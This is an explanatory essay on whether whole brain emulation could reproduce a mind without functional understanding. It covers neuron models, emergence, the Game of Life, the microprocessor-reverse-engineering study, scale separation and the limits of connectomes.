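# Emulating the Brain Without Understanding It: Are Low-Level Neural Dynamics Enough for a Mind?

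## The claim that a brain can be copied without being understood

Whole brain emulation, which science fiction writers usually call uploading, is a proposal to copy a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, use the scan to build a model of the brain's parts and their connections, and run that model on a computer. If the model were faithful enough, it would respond to the world much as the original brain would have.

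The standard statement of the idea is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that grew out of a May 2007 workshop. The field is still small, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The Allen Institute's article about that report, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, describes human emulation as a matter of when rather than if, though probably a few decades off. The report itself is more guarded, and treats which biological details an emulation needs as a central, unresolved question.

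Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the goal as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". The proposal is unusual in how little knowledge it requires. An engineer who builds an aeroplane knows what the wings are for, but on this view an engineer could emulate a brain without knowing what a given patch of cortex is for.

### Neurons, synapses and local rules

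A neuron is a cell that keeps a small voltage across its membrane. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses, the junctions between neurons. There, the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. Sandberg and Bostrom use round figures of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections for a human brain. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

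A connectome on its own does nothing, any more than a circuit diagram does. To run it, a modeller needs a rule for how each neuron changes from one moment to the next. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook, start from one of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Their section on *Integrate-And-Fire Models* treats the membrane as a store of electric charge with a slow leak:

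τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

Here V is the voltage now, V₀ the resting voltage, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how fast charge leaks away and is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away. When V reaches the threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets V to a lower value.

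One step of the calculation takes a line of arithmetic. Let τ be 10 milliseconds, the resting voltage −70 millivolts, the threshold −50 and the input R·I a steady 30 millivolts (all but the time constant are round numbers chosen for the example). Suppose the voltage is −55. That is 15 above rest, so the leak contributes −15 and the input +30, which sum to +15. Dividing by τ gives a rise of 1.5 millivolts per millisecond, so one millisecond later the voltage is −53.5. Further steps give about −52.2, −50.9 and then −49.8, which is over the threshold, so the neuron fires and resets. With half the input, the leak and the input would cancel at −55 and the neuron would never fire.

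To run a network, a computer repeats this calculation for every neuron at every time step. Each spike adds a small jump to the voltage of the neurons downstream, scaled to the strength of the synapse. The rule is local, meaning that a neuron's next state depends only on its present state and its inputs. The calculation includes no information about whether the neuron helps to recognise faces or regulate breathing.

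### The claim and its qualification

Sandberg and Bostrom present the claim as a hypothesis under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding". They write that emulating a brain requires a database of all the necessary low-level information about it, and knowledge of the local update rules that determine how it changes from one state to the next. They distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how that structure responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Knowing why requires a functional account, which explains what the parts of a brain are for and how they jointly produce a capacity such as memory. They consider the two kinds of knowledge logically separate, and think it "entirely possible" that someone could learn everything about the parts and their interactions without any insight into how these produce intelligence or consciousness.

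Their example is coherent oscillation, the synchronized rhythmic firing of many neurons. Some neuroscientists have suspected that such rhythms bind the features of a thing into one concept. If they do, and if the rhythms arise from low-level properties of neurons and networks, then a correct and complete simulation of those properties will produce both the rhythms and the binding, whether or not the programmers had ever heard of the theory.

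The reasoning behind this claim is hard to fault as far as it goes. If the states of the parts, the rules and the inputs together determine what the brain does next, then a model with the same states, rules and inputs will do the same thing at every step. The argument does not assume that anyone understands the brain. It does assume that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts, even if the only way to discover that behaviour is to run them (philosophers call this weak emergence). It would fail for any property that did not follow from the parts even in principle.

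The problem is the word "necessary". A database of all the necessary information is sufficient by definition, but someone still has to decide what goes into it. Sandberg and Bostrom qualify the claim a page later: "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some grasp of higher-level phenomena to test their simulations. Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers on a successful project to understand a great many low-level phenomena broadly, while remaining far from a full understanding of the top-level ones.

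Even the short equation above depends on a judgement about function. *Neuronal Dynamics* reduces a spike to an event at a point in time because the spikes of a given neuron always have roughly the same shape, so the shape cannot carry information. That reason is sensible, but it is also a view about what spikes are for, and a modeller who held a different view would keep the shape.

Randal Koene, a participant in the Oxford workshop, thought the early planning had passed over the hard part, system identification, which means working out how an unknown "black box" turns inputs into outputs. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he said that the 2007 white paper, an early draft of the roadmap, dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address this problem. He argued that choosing a level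 of detail depends on system identification, because it forces people to ask what would count as a satisfactory emulation. He cited Ted Berger's work on neural prostheses as a small-scale proof that system identification is possible, and wanted to divide the brain into pieces small enough for the same treatment.

One milestone in the 2008 text is a demonstration that researchers can deduce all the relevant functional properties at some level from scan data. Researchers had not reached this milestone then, and they still have not. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge.

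### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast it with simulation. A simulation mimics the outward results of a system, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. In a footnote they put this formally. At time t the original system has a state x(t), an input I and an output O(t), and two functions govern it:

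x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The update function f turns the present state and input into the next state, and the output function g turns the state into something an observer can see. The model has its own state X, update function F and output function G. It counts as a simulation if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. (The formula in the footnote measures the gap between states, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, but the sentence around it refers to outputs, which makes the contrast with emulation sharper.) The simulation is also an emulation if F is the same function as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, such as storing voltages in volts instead of millivolts. This condition rules out a model that has different internal dynamics and gives the right outputs only because of a cleverly chosen G.

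According to the same footnote, chaotic systems cannot meet the strict definition because tiny initial differences grow without limit. The footnote suggests a softer standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory trace or report that there was none. They attribute this difference to an information bottleneck, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of its writer's brain. They also separate two criteria that the 2008 definitions combine. A model qualifies as a "minimal brain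 emulation" if it has certain kinds of biological content, while its faithfulness is a quantitative measure of how well its predictions match the biological reference. A model can therefore be a poor emulation, or an excellent simulation without being an emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a second, looser definition, in which an emulation contains all the relevant properties of a system and a simulation contains only some of them. They call the question of which properties are relevant "a crucial issue". It is easy to answer for a computer, because engineers designed the machine so that only the stored bits would matter. An emulator of an old computer can therefore reproduce its memory and processor and ignore the electronics of the transistors. The question is harder for the brain because no one has a design specification for it.

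### What would count as success

The roadmap ranks its success criteria in levels. The lowest levels are an inventory of parts, a complete scan and a database that combines them, none of which Sandberg and Bostrom count as emulation. The levels that matter for the question of a mind are the following.

| Level | Name | What the emulation must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Produce a substantial range of basic brain activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state |
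| 4 | Species-generic emulation | Produce the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Produce activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, and keep most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Fill a social role, such as a normal human job; in the limiting case, pass for the original person with people who knew them |
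| 6b | Mind emulation | Have subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |

A further criterion, 6c, asks whether the emulation would be the same person as the original, which is a separate problem about identity.

The steps between levels vary greatly in size. A model could reach level 3 by entering a sleep-like state, which is a long way from thinking. Observers could in principle check everything up to 6a by recording the model's activity, watching its behaviour or talking to it, but they have no comparable test for 6b. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how the top three criteria relate to one another, or how far levels 4 and 5 would entail them, and they confine their analysis to levels 1 to 5. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave consciousness out. The two main technical surveys of the field therefore contain no argument about whether an emulation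 would feel anything.

### The assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom list what has to be true for the project to work. The first condition, computability, is that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could compute the brain's activity, or at least all of it that makes a relevant difference to behaviour. They draw support from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can. They add that the thesis, even if true, does not show that the computation is feasible.

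The roadmap next assumes "non-organicism", which holds that emulation requires only the component parts and their functional interactions, not total understanding of the brain. This is the central claim restated as a premise. The roadmap does not prove it, and could hardly do so before anyone has built an emulation.

Scale separation is the assumption that there is a level between the atom and the whole brain below which a summary can replace the details. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without such a level. They propose to look for it by comparing models of different resolutions with one another and with the tissue being modeled.

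Two assumptions concern tractability. Scientists must understand the components at the lowest emulated level well enough to simulate them accurately, and it must be realistic to build a computer that can run the emulation. Choosing a lower level makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. The basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, so a molecular model would need little further theory, but the roadmap estimates that running it would take 10⁴³ operations per second. The estimate for a network of spiking neurons is 10¹⁸, but the modeller has to know far more about what a neuron contributes to replace its molecules with a summary.

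Brain-centredness is the assumption that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. The last item, multiple realizability, applies only to mind emulation at level 6b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the common example: many philosophers hold that very different physical states could all be the same pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* traces much of the idea's appeal to computing, where the same software runs on different hardware and no single physical process occurs in every machine that executes a "copy" command.

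### From the same dynamics to the same mind

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a functional emulation of fine enough resolution would bring some or all of the higher criteria with it, "assuming some supervenience thesis". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), McLaughlin and Bennett define the term with the slogan that a set of properties A supervenes on a set B if "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In their example, a forger copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because that supervenes on the molecules, but its price and authorship may differ, because they depend on history and the art market.

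If minds supervene on brains in this way, a perfect physical duplicate of a brain has a duplicate mind, even if whoever made it doesn't know why. Supervenience suits the emulator's claim because it doesn't include an explanation of how the mind depends on the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on supervenience, treats this as the notion's chief weakness, since supervenience means that one set of facts constrains another but doesn't explain what enforces the constraint. The entry adds that some mental states may depend on more than the brain. For example, seeing a tree and hallucinating one could involve identical brain activity and differ only in whether the tree is there.

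A computer running a model of a brain differs from the brain in nearly every physical respect, so the supervenience of minds on the physical does not settle whether the emulation would have a mind. The case for emulation depends on minds supervening on something the computer and the brain share, and the natural candidate is the pattern of causes and effects. Multiple realizability allows for this but does not establish it, because even if many materials could realise a mind, silicon might not be one of them.

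Computational functionalism would close the gap, because it holds that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation, whatever the material. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns that people slide into this view from weaker positions. Bare functionalism holds only that a mental state is what it is because of its causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Someone can accept that and still require concrete inputs and outputs, just as a model of an oven can't cook a real turkey. They could then deny that a brain model without a body is in pain, since nothing in the room tends to scream or pull away. Computational functionalism drops the requirement for concrete effects, and a stronger digital version holds that digital computation is enough. An emulation on an ordinary computer needs the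 digital version, or at least an argument that a digital approximation is close enough.

### Three separate questions

People who disagree about brain emulation are often answering different questions, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

One question is whether the right dynamics would be enough for cognition, such as remembering, reasoning, planning and recognising a friend. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that emulation up to and including the social-role level does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption. This is plausible, since people ordinarily judge one another to have these capacities by what they can do, and a model with the same dynamics and outputs could do the same things. But it can be disputed. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) defends the thesis of computational sufficiency, that the right kind of computational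 structure is enough for having a mind. He counts John Searle among its opponents, because Searle holds that a computation could duplicate human abilities without amounting to a mind.

Whether the same dynamics would suffice for conscious experience is a separate question. According to *Replication Ethics* (2017), a working emulation of a human brain would not have to be conscious unless one takes a functionalist view of consciousness, since one can imagine theories on which consciousness depends on the physical substrate as well as on the organisation. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) argues the opposite: in the limit of ever finer detail, an emulator will contain all the components of the biophysical system and must therefore have all its capacities, including conscious states. This inference is too quick, because a program contains a description of each component, and those who think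 the substrate matters dispute that this amounts to containing the component itself. The same paper also admits that nobody knows at what level of emulation consciousness would appear, so even a reader who accepts the argument cannot use it to tell whether a particular model is conscious.

The remaining practical question is whether anyone could build the right dynamics, or recognise them, without a functional account. The answer could be no even if the answers to the other two questions are yes. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that a one-to-one material copy of a brain would appear to meet every criterion, with the possible exception of personal identity. Making such a copy would require no theory of function, but nobody can do it. Any emulation that people could actually build would leave things out, so they would need some basis for choosing what to omit and a way to tell whether they chose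 well. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field lacks standardised criteria for evaluating an emulation, and they want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances as well as the prediction of neural activity. An emulation might pass such tests with very little theory behind it, but a failure would be harder to diagnose without one. If a model with 10¹⁵ connections never woke up, its builders would have to find the fault without knowing what any of those connections should be doing.

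## How the behaviour of a whole can follow from its parts

Sandberg and Bostrom think that someone could emulate a brain without understanding it because they expect the brain's behaviour to follow from its parts. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The parts of the brain obey local rules, which describe how a part's own state and the signals reaching it affect what it does next.
2. These rules, together with the starting state of every part and the inputs from outside, are enough to fix everything that the whole brain does.
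3. A model has the same rules, starting states and inputs as the brain.
4. Therefore the model does what the brain would have done.

If the model and the brain start in the same state, follow the same rules and receive the same inputs, they will be in the same state at the next moment. The same reasoning applies to each moment after that, so by mathematical induction they match at every later moment, and no one has to explain the behaviour to show this. If the rules involve chance, the model and the brain have the same possible futures with the same odds, though they may not follow the same one.

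Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. Premise 3 is about the quality of the copy, and most practical objections to emulation are to this premise. Premises 1 and 2 are about nature. Premise 2 is a stronger claim than it may seem, because someone could agree that neurons obey local rules in a dish or a small circuit and still suspect that a whole brain involves something more.

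### Gliders in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a toy world in which the first two premises are true by construction. It is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and time advances in steps. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise dies.

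Five live cells in the right arrangement make a pattern called a glider. Here # marks a live cell:

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The dead cells directly above the left end of the row and directly below its middle come to life because each has three. In each of the next three steps, two cells also die and two come to life. After the fourth step, the original shape is back, one cell further down and to the right.

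No cell has moved, and the rule has no term for gliders, movement or diagonals. A programmer who had never heard of gliders would still produce one by coding the rule and entering the right five cells. Other patterns emit gliders at regular intervals or destroy them on contact, and Conway proved that suitable arrangements of these patterns can carry out any computation. The arithmetic in such an arrangement depends entirely on a rule that only counts neighbours.

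In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) uses the Game of Life to define the kind of emergence the emulator relies on. He considers a system of small parts whose states change according to a "microdynamic". A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". External conditions include the starting state, anything that enters from outside and, if the system involves chance, the outcome of each chance event.

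A lone glider doesn't quite meet this definition, because anyone who has worked through its first four steps can calculate where it will be after four million. Bedau's better example is the R-pentomino, another pattern of five live cells, which spreads irregularly and throws off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it, and doing so shows that it settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps. No general method can decide in advance whether an arbitrary pattern will settle down, because some patterns are universal computers, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary program will stop (the halting problem).

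Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses a looser definition, in which a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles. Gliders meet that definition. Bedau wanted a definition that didn't depend on anyone's expectations, and he argues that even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to simulate a weakly emergent state to derive it. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, critics such as Wilson (2013) reply that his definition still concerns what people can know rather than what exists. Bedau also concedes that he has no proof that simulation is the only route, even for the R-pentomino. The argument for emulation doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it needs the brain's behaviour to be derivable by simulation, and a shortcut would only make that behaviour easier to derive.

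The roadmap's example, the coherent oscillations that may bind features into one concept, is meant to show the same thing. The equation for a single neuron does not specify this rhythm, just as Conway's rule does not specify gliders. The rhythm can arise when excitatory neurons drive inhibitory neurons, which then fire and silence the excitatory ones. The inhibition wears off after some milliseconds, the excitatory neurons recover at about the same time, and the cycle starts again.

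The comparison with Life makes the argument look stronger than it is, because Conway wrote Life's rule and nobody has to measure it. The rhythm depends on quantities that do have to be measured, such as how fast the inhibition wears off. A model with the wrong value might oscillate at the wrong frequency or not at all, which is why setting the parameters of neurons is such a serious problem. Although Life shows that simple local rules can produce surprising and complicated wholes, it cannot show that the brain is a system of that kind.

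### Strong emergence

Strong emergence is the possibility that the brain is not such a system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the idea reached its most developed form in C. D. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). In Broad's sense, the characteristic properties of a whole made of parts in some arrangement are emergent if nobody could deduce them "even in theory" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. Chalmers similarly calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level.

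Broad thought that the same parts in the same arrangement always have the same emergent property, but only because of an extra law linking the two levels, which he called "trans-ordinal". This law would also apply to a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a brain, so the duplicate would have all the emergent properties of the original. A software model would lack this law if its builders had learned its rules from single neurons and small circuits. They could add the law to the program, but only after discovering it by studying whole brains, which would give them the kind of knowledge they had hoped to do without.

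Strong emergence thus contradicts premise 2, because the parts would have local rules but those rules would be incomplete. How much this matters to an emulation depends on whether what emerges is a quality or a behaviour, a distinction Chalmers draws. An emergent quality might make no difference to what the parts do. A model could then match the brain spike for spike and lack only the quality, and premise 2 would hold for behaviour. Emergent behaviour is a bigger problem for emulation because it involves downward causation, in which a high-level arrangement makes the parts do something that their ordinary rules do not predict. If brains worked like this, a model that used only the ordinary rules would get even the behaviour of individual neurons wrong.

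Chalmers believes that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and he classes it as an emergent quality. His reasons concern experience, which is a separate question from what a brain does. He finds the idea of emergent behaviour coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it. He thinks it is most likely to be found in quantum mechanics, because on some interpretations a special law applies when a measurement occurs. Such a law would be very different from one about the arrangement of neurons.

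Bedau is harsher, calling strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complaining that its recent defenders all cited the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were then about 25 years old. The history of the idea also counts against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broad's outlook lost popularity soon after he wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry wore away the boundaries between levels. Physicists began to predict chemical bonds, which had been a plausible example of a property that no theory of the parts could predict.

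Physiologists would have evidence of strong emergence in the brain if they recorded everything that reaches a neuron in a behaving animal, used the neuron's known properties to predict when it would fire, and found that it fired at other times, in a way that depended on the state of the whole brain. They would still have to rule out a signal they had missed. Neurons respond to chemicals that diffuse through the tissue as well as to their synapses, so a model that left out those chemicals would fail even without strong emergence. Nobody can yet record all the inputs to a neuron in a behaving mammal, so strong emergence in brains has not been tested directly. The case against it rests on its poor record elsewhere and the lack of any positive evidence. Those who propose the extra law therefore bear the burden of proof.

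The physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) doesn't support strong emergence, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Anderson argued that we can't work out what large collections of particles will do from the fundamental laws alone, and that sciences such as chemistry and biology need their own concepts. But in a passage that appears in *Emergence Explained* (2008), he writes that the same fundamental laws control all the matter we know in any detail, and that we must start with reductionism, "which I fully accept". His argument is about what theorists can deduce, so it doesn't count against premise 2. If anything, it helps the case for emulation, because someone emulating a brain would copy the arrangement of an existing one rather than deduce it from physics.

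### A microprocessor copied from photographs

People have copied at least one complicated information-processing device, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, part by part. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical one ran the Atari Video Computer System. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how the Visual6502 team reconstructed it. The team dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 tiles, and used software and human labelling to trace the wires and transistors. This gave them a complete wiring diagram with 3,510 transistors, each a tiny switch. They inferred a further 1,018 from the circuit layout because they could not photograph the relevant layer.

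A simulator then computed the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording used it to run ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and got more than 250 frames of video per game. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow, the team had not reconstructed the joystick hardware, and the chip only got as far as starting each game up. Even so, the chip drew the right kind of pictures, although the simulator's rules cover only switches and voltages, not instructions, numbers or game characters.

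Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip as a neuroscientist would study a brain. They had perfect data and could interfere with any part. They also knew how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using small stores called registers and a unit for arithmetic. They could therefore check whether the standard methods of neuroscience produced the same explanation.

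In one experiment, the researchers disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only one game do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that only that game needed while starting up. A researcher who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

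The other analyses went much the same way.

| Analysis | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with recognisable roles such as storing a state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong "tuning" to brightness in a few transistors | The tuned examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
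| Looking for correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong ones across the group | Very simple interactions produce a pattern much like that in neural recordings |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ from region to region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another | Some true influences between regions | It missed others, such as the effect of the accumulator on the registers in Pitfall |
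| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

A correct copy of the chip produces the chip's rhythms whether or not they do anything, and a correct copy of a brain would do the same. In the roadmap's example, the builders would not need to know whether coherent oscillations bind concepts or are a side effect. They also would not learn which is true just by seeing the oscillations appear.

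Jonas and Kording blame the methods and the crude choice of "behaviours" for the failure to explain how the chip works. The study does not show that the chip or the brain is beyond understanding, and engineering students routinely learn how processors work. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They also warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains.

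The 6502 supports the sufficiency argument, but it is an easy case. Every transistor has three terminals and obeys the same known rule, so once the team had the wiring there was almost nothing left to measure. Neurons are partly random, come in hundreds of types and have several orders of magnitude more inputs, and a map of their connections doesn't show how each one turns inputs into outputs. A New Atlantis post on exaggerated claims about a simulated "cat brain" points out that nobody knows whether small errors in a model of a neuron would cancel out or add up to wildly different behaviour.

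The team also had some knowledge of function. They needed some idea of how such circuits are put together to infer the transistors they couldn't see, and anyone who has seen Space Invaders can tell whether the picture is right. This knowledge is far less than a full account of the processor, and it resembles the "some functional understanding" that Sandberg and Bostrom allow for. All of these differences between chips and brains bear on premise 3, the quality of the copy, and give no reason to doubt that a brain's behaviour follows from its parts.

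### Why a copy is not an explanation

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, recalls an essay in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. According to Brown, an engineer who traced the components and drew a circuit diagram would both understand the radio and know enough to reproduce it. For a radio, the diagram provides both because an engineer can read it. Jonas and Kording had the diagram of the 6502 and a working copy, but their analyses still did not explain how it computes.

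The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which Jonas and Kording adopt, help to separate the two. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure (the level of implementation). At the computational level, the part of the 6502 that adds finds the sum of two numbers. At the algorithmic level, it adds binary digits from right to left and carries where necessary. To add 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, it adds the right-hand digits to get 0 and carry 1, does the same in the next column because of the carry, and ends with 100, which is 4. At the level of implementation, transistors switch on and off.

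Someone who copies the transistors correctly has copied the adder. The copy follows the same procedure and gets the same sums because its parts are arranged the same way, whether or not anyone has thought of the circuit as adding. The copyist needs to know only the implementation, and would not learn from a printout of every voltage that the circuit adds. Similarly, The New Atlantis argues that Newton would not necessarily have found his laws of mechanics by perfectly simulating a falling apple.

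The same may be true of a brain. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the processor's. If it doesn't, an explanation will be harder to find and perhaps harder to state. Copying the brain wouldn't require an explanation, since the argument from parts to whole doesn't depend on modules.

Understanding how a system works does, however, let someone copying it take shortcuts. An engineer who knows that a block of transistors adds numbers can replace it with one line of code without changing the program's results. Without that knowledge, the engineer would have to simulate every transistor. Similarly, a brain modeller who doesn't know what a group of neurons does has to keep every detail that might matter.

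## How much of the brain and body an emulation must include

Including every detail that might matter would mean simulating individual atoms, which no foreseeable computer could do for a whole brain. Emulation therefore depends on scale separation, which would allow a model to replace the smallest details with a summary. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a separation, or at what scale. It is also unclear how much of the body the model should include, since a brain is normally connected to a spinal cord, a bloodstream and limbs.

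### When a summary can replace the details

Suppose a system has a slow quantity x and a fast quantity y, with time in milliseconds:

dx/dt = (12 − x − y) / 100

dy/dt = (2x − y) / 0.1

The second equation pulls y towards 2x. Dividing by 0.1 makes the pull strong, so y closes about two-thirds of any gap in a tenth of a millisecond. Dividing by 100 makes x sluggish. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, then half a millisecond later y has shot up to about 2.06, while x has crept up to about 1.05. By then y has almost caught up with 2x, and it keeps up from then on. A modeller can therefore write 2x in place of y in the first equation and throw the second one away:

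dx/dt = (12 − 3x) / 100

This single equation takes x to the same final value, 4. Ignoring the first half-millisecond of y's rise makes x wrong by only about 0.002.

Suppose dx/dt = f(x, y), and y settles at some value h(x) when x is held constant. A modeller can replace y with h(x), which gives dx/dt = f(x, h(x)), but only if y settles much faster than x changes and x alone determines where y settles. Otherwise x would change before y reached h(x), or y could have more than one resting value and the modeller would need to know its history to tell which one it had reached. Neuroscientists use this shortcut for the fastest gates in sodium channels, the pores that start a spike. They set the gates to the position they would reach at the present voltage instead of tracking them separately.

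Researchers still have to find h, which in a brain means measuring how a component responds to its surroundings. This takes less knowledge than a functional account of the component, but more than an image of it provides.

Sandberg and Bostrom give two examples of systems that allow this kind of replacement, lasers and computers. In a laser, atoms interact with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field to produce modes, which are patterns of light that grow and decay. An accurate model can follow the modes and ignore the atoms. Similarly, a model of a computer can follow the logical operations and ignore the electric currents.

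In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break up into smaller ones, and those into still smaller ones, with no scale below which everything has settled and above which everything is standing still. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that nobody can predict the large scale without simulating the entire small scale. This is slightly too strong, because engineers use rough summaries of the small eddies to predict averages, such as the drag on a wing. But they can't predict where a particular eddy will be a minute later. Brains could be similar, so a model that only summarizes the small-scale processes might behave like a typical human but not like the person whose brain it came from.

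Houweling and Brecht (2008), cited by Sandberg and Bostrom, found that stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's sensory decisions. This suggests that some summaries would be too coarse, because a model that replaced thousands of neurons with their average activity would miss such effects. The experiment doesn't show whether a summary could replace the chemistry inside each neuron.

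### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap adapts a list of possible levels from John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level representations, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
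| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
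| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level, less detailed models, and two suggested that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, but that fully accounting for the contributions of ion channels and molecules would probably require level 6 or a more detailed level. The poll results are informed guesses from a small group. The roadmap names only 13 participants, most of them already interested in emulation or related technologies.

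The guesses still matter to the argument, because a connectome with a simple spiking rule for each neuron is at level 4. Emulation at levels 5 and 6 requires facts about membranes and chemistry that a map of connections does not include.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Ion channels are pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. The mixture of channels determines how the neuron responds to its inputs, so two neurons with the same shape and connections could behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom report at least 143 genes for voltage-gated channels alone, and cells combine and modify the genes' products to make at least ten times as many variants. Electron microscopy, the standard way to map connections, reveals very little about which channels a neuron has, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Recordings of activity help, but different mixtures of channels can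 produce the same recording, which is called degeneracy.

The best evidence that wiring is not enough comes from neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) draws on a review of their effects by Bargmann and Marder (2013). Modulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, and can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, modulators can affect every neuron and synapse. These changes leave the wiring diagram the same, so the diagram alone cannot determine what a circuit does.

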